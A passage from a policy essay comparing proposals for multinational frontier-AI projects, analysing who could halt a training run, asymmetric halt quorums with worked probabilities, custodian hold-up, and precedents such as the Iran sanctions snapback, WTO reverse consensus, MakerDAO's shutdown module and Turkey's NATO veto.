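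- The member states could impose a pause against the organisation's wishes, and a large enough minority of them would suffice.
- A minority could also use remote off-switches on the chips. The strategy's author gives about 30 percent of members as an illustration, while allowing that the right figure might be higher than 50 percent.
- In extreme cases, a state with the weapons to do it could attack the sites.

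The proposed threshold is low because countries might collude to shield a dangerous project or decline to act. If 30 percent are enough to halt development, the other 70 percent can't protect the project by doing nothing. The threshold is still meant to be high enough to prevent one country or a few from abusing the switch. Small states would also have some real power, which they rarely get in agreements about advanced technology.

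In an organisation of nine members, any three could switch off the chips, so work could continue only if at least seven were willing. This makes development much easier to halt than under Bostrom's proposal, which requires six of nine members to agree to stop. Unlike a vote in Intelsat for AGI, the switch-off could also go ahead against American wishes.

Giving every member an equal vote would have strange effects in a bigger organisation. With seven or more members, the United States and China together would fall short of 30 percent. With 90 members, the 27 countries of the European Union would have exactly enough. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Neither country seems likely to hand over its chips on those terms. They would probably ask for votes weighted by computing power or population,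 and one country could then hold 30 percent by itself.

The proposal also doesn't specify how much the off-switch would turn off. The sites would run finished models as well as train new ones, and much of the economy could come to depend on them. If the switch stopped every chip, it would cut off hospitals and banks along with the suspect run, and governments would hesitate to use it even when they were fairly worried. A switch for a single site or job would be easier to use, but someone would first have to identify which job was dangerous.

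If a state left the agreement and kept the hardware on its territory, the organisation could no longer control access to it, but off-switches built into the chips could still disable it.

### Plans that leave the halt to the host, or to nobody

Bostrom's plan is the clearest about who can halt development. The company is subject to the law of the country where it is based, which in his main example is the United States. That government could forbid particular lines of development, or halt work on more advanced models until they met safety and security standards, without any foreign government's agreement. The company could also stop voluntarily, since it chooses which products to develop.

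Foreign governments would have less direct means of stopping the company. They could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country, but some shares might carry more votes than others. Bostrom gives an example with classes of 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and suggests that founders and other key parties might receive the shares with the most votes. A foreign state could therefore own a fifth of the company and have very little say over whether it paused development. It could also apply diplomatic pressure, sue in American courts if the company's charter committed it to a public purpose, or seize any data centers on its own soil.

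The American government might also have less power to halt development than it appears to. Bostrom observes that a company could fend off a shutdown by raising the prospect of Chinese competition. He also recommends keeping some data centers and intellectual property, possibly including the model weights, outside the United States, so that an American seizure would miss them. A shutdown order might miss them too. It would probably work while the directors and engineers lived in America and obeyed it. But a foreign host government with a data center and a copy of the weights could continue without those people, and it would gain both by seizing the local site, which is Bostrom's last resort for foreign governments.

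Under the proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), by contrast, work stops unless somebody shows that it is safe. The consortium's researchers would first try to build provably safe models that matched existing ones. They would slowly move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues also want methods to abort a training run that shows signs of dangerous capabilities.

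However, they set out these rules without saying who would judge the proof or order the abort, and without providing for a vote to settle disputes between members. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium, with innovation going ahead once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. It doesn't specify which leaders must agree, so if Washington were satisfied and Beijing were not, both could claim to be following the rule.

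Hausenloy and colleagues are much more specific about runs outside the facility. They propose that member governments require cloud companies to refuse any training run above a set size, and they suggest 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Each government would enforce the ban at home, and members would verify one another's enforcement.

The Oxford blueprint has no rule for halting development and no voting rule. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders to run the partnership with considerable freedom, overseen by member states, and to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects. This suggests that the leaders would make the initial decision to stop. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the members could overrule that decision, and say they don't want to pre-empt the founding members' choices.

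The omission is easier to understand because these countries are behind and fear a halt imposed by someone else. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can degrade the service or cut it off. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want the partnership to minimise its use of computing power that is located in non-member countries or foreign-owned. They concede that the chips themselves would in practice be American. A chip licence that needed renewing would give the United States a power to halt development that was not in the partnership's own rules.

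The proposals also mention a collaboration between GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol, in which national computing centers contribute to shared training while each keeps control of its own data and machines. A country in that position can always withdraw its center, but it can't stop the others from continuing.

| Plan | Where the compute sits | Who may order a halt | Vote | Who can enforce it physically |
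|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Not stated; apparently the members, voting by equity | Apparently a simple majority, which the United States has alone; no number given for the kill switches | Each host at its own sites; founders' leaders, if the kill switches work |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | A few remote sites, at first the largest existing ones | The joint organisation, or a minority of members against its wishes | About 30 percent of members, as an illustration | The hosts; members through remote off-switches; states able to attack the sites |
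| Open Global Investment | A company's data centers, some of them abroad | The government of the company's home country; the company itself | None between states; two-thirds of the keyholders for the optional switch | The home government; keyholders; foreign hosts at local sites |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | One facility on neutral ground, or fewer than ten labs | No named body; work stops unless proven safe | Not stated | Presumably the host and the staff; each member for runs on its own territory |
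| Oxford blueprint | A few core facilities, possibly linked to national centers | Not stated; probably the appointed leadership at first | Not stated | Presumably each host at its own sites |

### Spreading the sites or gathering them

MacAskill and Bostrom would spread the data centers across countries because they worry about what the leading government might do. Bostrom argues that the United States is less likely to attempt a seizure if it knows that it would not capture important assets abroad. MacAskill would keep half of the chips in the United States, partly to make the project acceptable there and partly because electricity is generally cheaper, and the power supply easier to expand, than in most of the other founding countries.

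Abecassis and colleagues have a more practical reason for using several sites, since the members' machines are already in different places. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, France is building another supercomputer, and the European Union plans five centers with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues still expect concentrated chips to perform somewhat better, and they want fewer core facilities than member countries so that enough good researchers work together.

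The argument for gathering the chips in one place is based on a different fear, that the model itself will become dangerous or that somebody will build one in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model can improve rapidly during training, so testing it afterwards is not enough. They want constant supervision, which they think requires a central facility. The facility would be cut off from the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and work in separate compartments.

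The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy adds that inspectors could follow chips from the factory to a few approved sites and check how many had accumulated there. Having few sites would also make them easier to secure, and they would be far from cities so that an attack would harm fewer people. The strategy lists distributed training among the defensive measures that leading developers might adopt if governments wait too long to cooperate. MacAskill and Bostrom recommend distributed training as protection against a powerful host, but this plan treats it as one of the things that could make a dangerous project harder to stop.

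Much of this disagreement depends on whether shared off-switches would still work if the host country turned hostile. If they would, gathering the chips in one country adds fairly little risk, because a host that seized the building would have machines that don't run. If the host could disable the switches, it would keep the entire project. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would keep only half of the chips if it disabled the switches, and it still couldn't read the model as long as the encryption held.

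It is hard to be very confident in a shutdown switch that a government can tamper with undisturbed inside its own building. A few large, known sites in different countries therefore seem better than a single one. They would lose some of the advantages of a central facility, but inspectors can watch four buildings nearly as well as one. Advocates of both approaches come close to proposing this. Hausenloy and colleagues would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, though they warn that it would weaken security and control.

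Another possible way to avoid a powerful host is to put the project in a neutral country. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Its police could still enter the building, but a small state would have trouble keeping a stolen project if both great powers objected. A large alliance would be much harder to pressure from outside. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a consortium of governments would have more hard power and fewer potential adversaries than a project in one country. This would protect the consortium from extortion and theft, but also make it harder for outsiders to stop.

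In the near term, the existing distribution of chips may matter more than any plan. According to figures used by Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six G7 members had 79,000 between them. A joint organisation that began with the largest existing training centers would therefore begin mostly on American soil, whatever its later plans. MacAskill's equal split would require the partners to build or buy a great many chips before the project could be large. If the project started before they had done so, the American government would at first physically control nearly all of its computing power.

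## Rules that make halting easier than continuing

An asymmetric quorum is a rule under which fewer custodians are needed to stop a run than to continue it. The proposal to let about 30 percent of members switch off a joint project's chips is one example. With nine custodians, any rule that requires six or more to continue the run has this effect. If six are required, four withdrawals stop the run.

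The case for such a rule is that continuing a dangerous run can do more harm than stopping a safe one. Custodians who stop a safe run lose some weeks and can resume from the last checkpoint, while those who let a dangerous run continue may end up with a model that nobody can control. The difference is smaller if a rival outside the project keeps training, because the members may lose their lead during the delay.

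### What a custodian's silence does

The simplest rule is a positive vote, where the run continues until enough custodians vote to halt it. A government that is undecided, unreachable or afraid of its partners therefore helps keep the run going by not voting to halt it.

A training run can be made to depend on a permission that lapses unless custodians keep renewing it, such as a key or chip licence. The run then stops by default, so a custodian who does nothing helps to stop it.

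A project could also use a standing stop, which one custodian or a small group can trigger and which stays in force unless a majority overturns it. The stop can be made very easy to trigger because the other members can reverse a mistaken one, although the machines sit idle until they do.

Suppose three of nine custodians don't respond during a crisis. If halting takes four votes, four of the remaining six must agree. If continuing takes six renewals, any one of the six can stop the run by refusing. If overturning a stop takes five votes, five of the six must vote to resume the run.

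When permission to continue lapses unless it is renewed, renewal may become a formality. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), a study of emergency powers in blockchain finance, mentions Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. Other laws may depend on it, which gives legislators a reason to keep renewing it. Members that have spent billions on a training run could feel similar pressure to keep renewing its permission.

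### How often nine custodians would stop the right run

In a simple example, nine custodians examine the evidence separately. Each votes to halt with probability 0.7 if the run is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe. These numbers are invented so that quorums can be compared. The chance that exactly j custodians vote to halt is C(9, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(9 − j), where p is 0.7 or 0.05 and C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j custodians from nine. The chance of a stop is the sum of these chances for every j from the halt quorum up to nine.

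| Halt quorum | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 99.998% | 37% |
| 2 of 9 | 99.96% | 7.1% |
| 3 of 9 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 of 9 | 97.5% | 0.06% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | About one in 900,000 |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | Practically none |

These are the chances for a single vote, where a quorum of four looks very good and requiring unanimity to halt is nearly useless. If the custodians vote every week for half a year, the chance of stopping a safe run at least once rises to 1.7 percent with a quorum of four, 20 percent with three and 85 percent with two. This calculation treats each week's mistakes as independent. In practice a government that is wrongly worried in March will probably still be worried in April, so there would be fewer separate false alarms.

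The best quorum depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous run than to stop a safe one. Suppose one in ten runs that come to a vote is dangerous. Over 10,000 votes, lowering the quorum from four to three would stop about 21 more dangerous runs and 69 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous run is at least 3.3 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Lowering it from three to two would stop about four more dangerous runs and 566 more safe ones, so missing a dangerous run would have to be about 147 times as bad. Lowering it from two to one would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous run were about 6,500 times as bad. People who think a missed danger could be catastrophic may accept even that ratio.

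These calculations also depend on whether custodians can be reached. If each custodian is unreachable 5 percent of the time, a positive vote with a quorum of four stops 95.7 percent of dangerous runs and 0.05 percent of safe ones. A permission that lapses without six renewals stops 98 percent of dangerous runs and 0.8 percent of safe ones. The lapsing permission misses fewer than half as many dangerous runs but wrongly stops about fourteen times as many safe ones.

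### When custodians do not judge independently

Governments share intelligence, talk to each other and follow their allies, so their votes may not be independent. The Condorcet Jury Theorem holds that a majority of independent and reasonably competent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists common sources of information, deliberation and strategic voting as reasons why votes may be correlated, and concludes that adding voters achieves little if they will all vote the same way.

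*Bridging Dependence* (2026) offers a simple model of this, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise follows their own judgement. The middle column below shows what happens if the nine custodians receive the same intelligence report, which is as accurate as any one of them, and each follows it half the time. The last column shows what happens if six custodians always vote as a bloc and the other three judge for themselves.

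| Halt quorum | Shared report: dangerous / safe runs stopped | Bloc of six: dangerous / safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 99.4% / 24% | 99.2% / 19% |
| 3 of 9 | 90% / 4.8% | 80% / 5% |
| 4 of 9 | 82% / 4.0% | 70% / 5% |
| 6 of 9 | 69% / 1.5% | 70% / 5% |
| 9 of 9 | 16% / 0.02% | 24% / practically none |

With a quorum of four, the shared report makes false stops about sixty times as likely and raises the share of missed dangers from 2.5 to 18 percent, because an error in the report misleads several custodians at once.

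The bloc has an even stronger effect. The three parties outside it can stop the run against its leader's wishes only if the quorum is three or lower. If the quorum is four, the leader decides alone. A project dominated by one alliance therefore has a reason to choose a lower quorum than the independent calculation suggests.

A good joint report could make every custodian more accurate, but sharing information can also lead them all to make the same mistake. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work by Ladha showing that groups can do better than independent voters if their members tend to err in different cases. A project could encourage this by having separate teams test the model in different ways and report to different custodians before they compare results.

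### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. Restoring the sanctions by an ordinary resolution would have required nine of the fifteen votes in the Security Council and no veto, so Russia or China could have blocked it. Resolution 2231 instead put the burden of winning a vote on those who wanted the relief to continue.

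Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes the snapback procedure. A participant that saw "significant non-performance" first took the matter to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. The participant could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution got fewer than nine votes or a permanent member vetoed it, the old sanctions returned automatically. Britain or France could therefore start the process and veto any attempt to stop it. Germany could also start it, but had no veto.

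The first dispute was about who still had the right to trigger the snapback. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and tried to invoke the snapback in August 2020. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) published, it argued that the resolution gave it a right that leaving the agreement could not alter. Other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant.

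Britain, France and Germany invoked the mechanism on August 28, 2025, citing a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. On September 19, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months received the same vote, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions formally returned on September 28.

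China, Iran and Russia called the invocation "null and void". They argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and had not completed the dispute process. The second objection had some basis, because the Europeans had opened that process in 2020 and then suspended it. But Iran's breach of the uranium limit was very large, so the invocation looks more like a contested use of the power than an abuse of it.

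The disagreement continued after the vote. Russia, China and Iran maintain that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended in October 2025, while the Europeans maintain that all the earlier sanctions are back in force (Security Council Report, 2026). In March 2026, Russia and China tried to block a discussion of the committee that oversees the sanctions and lost by 11 votes to 2, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026). Russia's representative confirmed that the two countries had also blocked the Council's programme of work for that month, according to a United Nations transcript. In September the committee still had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

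The voting rule worked as intended, but it could not make Russia and China cooperate with the result. A halt order disputed in the same way would not stop chips in a country that considered it void. Keys that expire would be more reliable because they don't depend on the host accepting the order.

### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an even more lopsided rule. Under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, adopting a panel's report on a dispute required consensus, so the losing government could block it. The WTO adopts a report unless there is a consensus against it (Palmeter and Mavroidis 2012, *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*). The winner would have to join that consensus, which it has no reason to do. *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* notes that the same rule applies to setting up a panel. An accused government therefore cannot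 stop another member from starting a case against it.

For a training run, this would let one custodian order a halt that only all nine, including that one, could lift. Very few projects would accept this, although it might be reasonable for a halt of a few days.

The dispute at the WTO was about the Appellate Body, which heard appeals against panel reports. The United States complained, among other things, that the body disregarded its 90-day deadline, which the Office of the US Trade Representative lists first among the body's alleged rule violations. Filling seats still required ordinary consensus, so the United States could block appointments until the body could no longer hear appeals. A government that lost a case could then appeal anyway, leaving the ruling unenforceable unless the two sides had agreed on a substitute for the body.

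Opponents who lacked the votes to reverse a decision thus obstructed it another way, as Russia and China later did with the Iran committee. Before the run begins, a project with a rule that favours halting should name the people who will review any halt, and their replacements. Otherwise one government could keep a halt in place, or undermine it, by refusing to fill a vacancy.

### Emergency pauses in blockchain finance

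Blockchain finance provides many more cases, most of them in response to thefts. Its lending and trading services are programs that run on networks of computers with no single owner, and a thief who finds a flaw can drain a service's funds very quickly. Many services therefore let someone pause the program or freeze stolen money.

MakerDAO, a lending service that issued a token meant to be worth one dollar, was designed so that a minority of its voters could shut it down. Holders of another token, MKR, voted on its rules. MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* describes two ways to close the service, by an executive vote or by depositing 50,000 MKR in the Emergency Shutdown Module, which destroyed the deposit at once. The required deposit was meant to be significant but smaller than a majority. One purpose of the shutdown power was to protect users if a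 malicious majority took control, according to *Emergency Shutdown* by Sky, as MakerDAO is now called.

However, the majority could disarm the module. If holders deposited too few tokens to trigger a shutdown, the majority might disable it before others joined them, and their deposit would be gone. Sky's guide therefore advises holders to coordinate first and preferably conceal how many tokens they have committed. After a successful shutdown, the service could be restarted, and the remaining holders could vote to compensate those who had triggered it, but they were not obliged to.

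In May 2022 MakerDAO held a vote on raising the deposit required to shut down its service from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* tests whether an attacker could profit from a shutdown. At $1,500 per token, the deposit would cost $225 million. The attacker could also borrow up to 110,000 MKR, sell them, and buy them back after the shutdown pushed the price down to $75. That would earn about $157 million, so the attacker would lose about $68 million overall.

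The same analysis identifies two problems that a higher price doesn't solve. A government-backed attacker might not care about the loss. Honest holders who discovered a fatal flaw would do better to sell their tokens than to destroy them, so the people with the best reason to use the module might not use it. The analysis suggests that members consider disabling the module. Sky (2025) proposed doing so in May 2025 by raising the required deposit to infinity, and the module is now out of use.

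Elem and Talmon attribute the end of MakerDAO's shutdown power to the risk of malicious triggering and the enormous cost of winding the service down. They add that no major service has fully shut down by collective vote in a crisis. MakerDAO's experience is therefore evidence that people feared abuse and struggled to set a fair price for using the power, but not that anyone abused it.

Smaller pauses have been used much more often. Elem and Talmon examined 52 well-documented interventions. Small groups of key holders carried out 38 of them and scored 38 percent on average for containing the damage. Appointed councils carried out nine and scored 54 percent. The five cases they classify as collective votes scored 88 percent, but some of these came after others had already frozen the money. The scores are weak evidence that councils are better at stopping thefts, because there are so few cases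 and the kinds of attack were very different.

One of the five shows how a low quorum for stopping can be combined with a high quorum for deciding what happens next. In May 2025, a thief took $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui network. The network's validators (the operators who approve transactions) froze $162 million of it by refusing to process payments from the thief's addresses. Returning the money required changing the network's software. Cetus asked for a vote, and 90.9 percent of the voting stake was in favor.

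People often dispute whether such powers are legitimate. The exchange Bybit listed the VeChain network as having a hidden ability to freeze funds. VeChain replied that its users had authorised the blocklist by vote in 2019, and that no administrator could use it alone. Elem and Talmon also measured the tone of 271 online posts about interventions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and got an average of 0.028. They read this as a tendency to accept emergency action, though the average is practically neutral.

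A power to stop can also expire too early. The trading service Balancer let its team pause its older pools of money only for a fixed period, after which nobody could. When an attacker exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools but could no longer pause some of the older ones, and the theft succeeded. A training project should let the permission to continue expire but keep the power to stop for as long as the run lasts.

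### Saboteurs and safeguards

A low halt quorum makes a run vulnerable to sabotage as well as honest error. A member with a rival project at home may vote to halt to gain time to catch up, or demand payment for not halting. If any four of nine custodians can halt the run, a safe run has a 0.06 percent chance of being stopped at any one vote when all nine are honest. One saboteur raises this to 0.6 percent, two to 4.4 percent and three to 26 percent, while four can stop the run whenever they like.

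Members may also dishonestly refuse to halt. If three members profit so much from the run that they would never vote to halt it, a quorum of four stops only 74 percent of dangerous runs instead of 97.5 percent. Raising the quorum to six would protect the run from up to five saboteurs, but four members determined to continue could then prevent any halt. The right quorum depends on whether saboteurs or members who refuse to halt are more likely, and people will disagree about that depending on whether they fear the model or their partners more.

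Time limits greatly reduce the training time lost to false stops when the quorum is low. Suppose that any two custodians can stop the run for a week. With weekly votes over half a year, honest mistakes would cause about two false stops and 13 days of delay. If one custodian could stop the run alone, mistakes would cause nearly ten false stops and more than two months of delay. A stop longer than a week could then require four votes, which honest custodians rarely reach by mistake. The number of stops per custodian would also need a limit, because a saboteur could otherwise trigger a new one each time the last expired. Even with evidence of a real danger, convincing two more governments could still take longer than a week.

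Charging for a halt is harder to get right. MakerDAO's module destroyed the deposit even when the alarm was justified. A project could instead return the deposit if reviewers found that the custodian had good grounds. But any sum large enough to deter a great power might prevent a small country from acting. Suspending a custodian's right to trigger short stops would be fairer, since it would burden rich and poor states equally.

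The members can also limit the scope of a stop. In Elem and Talmon's sample, pauses limited to particular accounts or functions contained damage about as well as broader ones, with average scores of 43.5 and 40.4 percent. In a joint project, stopping one suspect training job while other work continues would make a false alarm less disruptive and sabotage less rewarding.

All of these safeguards rely on a review after the stop. The snapback allowed up to 35 days of argument before anyone could notify the Council, but participants worried about a dangerous model would want to stop first and argue afterwards. Elem and Talmon recommend publishing the criteria for an intervention before any incident occurs. For a training run, these could include specific test results that justify a halt, so that reviewers could check for those results rather than rely on judging a government's sincerity.

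Reviewers can infer very little about motive from one mistaken vote, but they can infer more from a record of votes. An honest custodian with a 5 percent error rate has only about a 1 percent chance of voting to halt three or more times in ten votes on safe runs. Among nine honest custodians, however, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 percent. Such a record would justify asking the government for its evidence, but expelling the government on that basis alone would sometimes punish an honest member.

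## Extortion by a custodian who can stop the run

A custodian that can stop a training run can also demand payment for letting it continue. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a veto to extract a better deal from others who have already sunk money into a project. The custodian may know that the run is safe, unlike one that raises a false alarm in good faith.

### Why sunk money creates bargaining power

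Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use a printing press to illustrate the problem. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 for running it. Once the press is in place, the owner's best offer from anyone else is $3,500 a day. The publisher can then look for an excuse to cut the rent to just above $3,500, because the owner would still do better to accept than to change customers. The publisher can take up to $2,000 a day that the owner was counting on.

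The owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper without a press loses money every day, so the owner can demand a higher rent. The owner might justify it by alleging breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs, claims that are hard to disprove in court. Even an illegal threat to remove the press can work, because the publisher can't afford to wait for a court to rule.

Contracts give only partial protection. *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein, 2009) argues that they are always incomplete, because they cannot cover every future contingency in terms a court could enforce. *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership* (Hart and Moore) describes a buyer who must invest before anyone knows exactly what service it will need. If buyer and seller later split the gains equally, the buyer pays the whole cost of the investment but gets half the return, so it will probably invest too little.

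The usual remedy is to put everything under one owner. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body, with a price formula and compulsory arbitration. According to Klein and colleagues, demand then grew far beyond what the parties had expected, General Motors found the price intolerable, and it bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. The economist Oliver Williamson also thought that bringing a transaction inside one firm reduces this kind of opportunism, although *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* criticizes him for never explaining precisely how. For a multinational training run, a single owner would put one government in control, which split custody is meant to prevent, so the members have to find other ways to limit hold-up.

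### What one veto is worth

Suppose a group of partners has spent 80 on a run, and spending another 20 will finish it and produce a model worth 100. A custodian that has invested nothing, such as a state that only keeps a key, can stop the run by refusing to cooperate.

Before the run began, this custodian had no bargaining power. The whole project would cost 100 and yield 100, so the partners would have abandoned it rather than pay anything extra. Once they have spent 80, that money is gone whether they finish or not. Spending the last 20 brings them 100, a gain of 80, and stopping brings them nothing. If the two sides bargain as equals, they split the gain and get 40 each. After subtracting the 80 they had already spent, the partners have lost 40 on the project.

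The custodian can claim less if the partners have an alternative:

| Situation | Custodian's claim | Left for the partners, not counting the 80 already spent |
|---|---|---|
| The run is worthless if it stops | 40 | 40 |
| The partners could sell the half-trained model for 30 | 25 | 55 |
| The partners could finish without the custodian for an extra 10 | 5 | 75 |

In the last case the partners would have 70 without the custodian and 80 with it, so the two sides have only 10 to divide. The extra cost has to include what the partners would lose while preparing another site. If that cost were 80 or more, they would have no useful alternative and the claim would return to 40.

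The claim also grows as the run proceeds. It is 10 when the partners have spent 20, and 30 when they have spent 60. The incentive to extort is therefore strongest near the end, when the model is also most capable and a custodian is most likely to have an honest reason to stop the run. The partners could find it hard to tell extortion from an honest stop.

Real custodians would usually be investors too, which reduces the risk of extortion. If nine members have equal stakes and each has a veto, equal bargaining gives each a ninth of the 80, or about 9, which is what they would have received anyway. A member that would lose less from a stop can demand more. If a stop would be worth 18 to one member because it has a rival project at home, that member can claim about 25, leaving about 7 for each of the others. The members most likely to extort the others are those with a rival project, a small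 investment or a government that has lost interest.

### Several vetoes at once

If three outside custodians each have a veto and everyone bargains together as equals, each custodian gets 20 of the 80 that finishing the run is worth, and the partners keep the other 20. With nine such custodians, the partners keep only 8. The run gets finished in both cases, but it may not if the custodians name their prices separately. If three custodians each demand 30, the total is 90, which is more than finishing is worth, so the partners would rather give up.

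The legal scholar Michael Heller called this kind of situation an anticommons, in which many people can keep others from using a resource and it goes to waste. In a commons, such as a fishing ground, many people may use the resource and nobody can keep the others out, so they overuse it. Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* examines why many Moscow shops stood empty after communism while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods.

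Buchanan and Yoon (2000) modelled this formally in *Symmetric Tragedies*. Their example is a car park where drivers need a permit from each of several owners, who set their prices independently. Each owner ignores the business the others lose when it raises its price. As the number of owners grows, the use of the car park and the owners' total income fall towards zero.

The same mathematics applies to a training run if the custodians don't know how much the partners would pay. Suppose they think any value from 0 to 160 is equally likely. A single custodian does best by demanding 80, which gives the run an even chance of continuing. Nine custodians would each demand 16, for a total of 144, and the run would continue only one time in ten. Their combined expected income would be about 14, compared with 40 for the single custodian, so both they and the partners would be worse off.

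Buchanan and Yoon assume that the owners can't agree on a joint price. Nine governments that meet every month probably could, so their result is a worst case. It is more likely if officials negotiate through nine separate ministries under a deadline.

### Whether AI runs are more exposed than other projects

Hold-up is worse when delay does more harm. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not, and suggest that this was because a book can wait for another printer. A frontier run in a close race is more like a newspaper, because a six-week quarrel over money could use up much of a company's lead, based on Amodei's estimate of the gaps between leading American companies.

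The chips also lose value while they stand idle, because better ones keep appearing. If $10 billion worth of chips lost an assumed 30 percent of their value in a year, a custodian could cause an average loss of about $58 million a week just by hesitating.

In other respects AI runs are less exposed than a car factory. A die for stamping Mustang doors is useful only to Ford, but a data center can train another model or serve other customers, so the owners of the other sites could recover some of their money if the run stopped. They could also move a checkpoint to a new site within hours if the key scheme allowed it. Chips can be shipped too, though not from the territory of the custodian making the threat.

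Partners who expect to keep working together have another reason not to extort each other. Klein and colleagues argue that a firm will not cheat if the future business it would lose is worth more than the gain. Suppose membership is worth 5 a year to a custodian that discounts the future at 10 percent a year. An indefinite membership is then worth 50, more than a single extorted payment of 40. If the custodian expects the project to last only five more years, membership is worth 19, less than the payment.

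This protection is weak in a project that might build artificial general intelligence. Klein and colleagues note that cooperation that depends on future dealings breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. A government that expected the finished model to make its partners unnecessary might treat the current run as the last round. A joint run in a close race seems more exposed to hold-up than most industrial projects, unless the members can replace a site quickly.

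### Turkey and the enlargement of NATO

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Every existing member had to ratify their admission, so Turkey could block it. Turkey wanted the two countries to extradite people it accused of terrorism, act against the Kurdish militant group PKK and lift restrictions on arms exports. In a commentary, researchers at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs called Turkey's demand that the two countries change their laws "preposterous", and found it again, more softly worded, in the agreement that followed.

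The three governments signed that agreement, the *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022), in Madrid on June 28. Finland and Sweden promised to investigate and stop fundraising and recruitment by the PKK. EUobserver reported that they also confirmed they had no national arms embargoes against Turkey.

Signing the memorandum did not end Turkey's demands. The next day, Turkey announced that it would seek 33 extraditions, according to The Vibes' *Turkey seeks extraditions from Finland, Sweden under Nato deal* (2022), which describes the memorandum as non-binding. In August, its justice minister warned that extraditing people for ordinary crimes would not be enough, Bianet reported. Turkey approved Finland's membership in March 2023 but not Sweden's. By that July, Sweden had amended its constitution, changed its laws and resumed arms exports to Turkey, according to a joint statement published by NATO (2023).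 The Turkish parliament ratified Swedish membership only in January 2024, after 20 months of delay by Spicer's count in *US envoy sees rapid F-16s sale to Turkey after Sweden NATO bid* (2024).

The United States was bargaining too. Turkey wanted American F-16 fighters, and 29 senators wrote to President Biden in February 2023 that they might consider the sale only if Turkey's parliament agreed to admit both countries (Congressional Research Service (2023)). The American government approved the $23 billion sale hours after Turkey delivered its ratification document, according to PBS's *U.S. approves sale of fighter jets to Turkey and Greece* (2024). The sale covered 40 new aircraft and upgrades to 79 others. Turkey gained only permission to buy these, since it would pay for them itself.

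It is hard to say how much Turkey gained from its veto. According to Sweden Abroad, the website of Sweden's embassies, the country was already working on the tougher terrorism laws. The applicants also hadn't sunk money in a joint project, although each month outside the alliance was a risk to them. The most relevant fact for a training run is that Turkey kept its veto after obtaining the memorandum, so it could keep asking for more. A custodian that renews a key every week would be in the same position.

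### Iran and the Eurodif enrichment plant

France, Belgium, Spain and Italy set up a company called Eurodif to build a plant in southern France to enrich uranium for power stations. Iran joined by lending $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and in return received an indirect right to 10 percent of Eurodif's capital and output, as the French Court of Cassation set out in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989).

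After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned nuclear power, cancelled its purchases and stopped paying, but the other partners could finish the plant without Iran. According to a French Senate report, Genton (1980), *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, the first units started up in 1979 and the whole plant was due to reach full capacity in 1982.

France was in a much stronger position because it hosted the plant and still owed Iran the billion dollars. Eurodif put its losses from Iran's default at more than 9 billion francs and asked for arbitration. In October 1979 a Paris court froze the money France owed. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982, a higher court overturned that decision in 1984, and Iran lost its last appeal in 1989.

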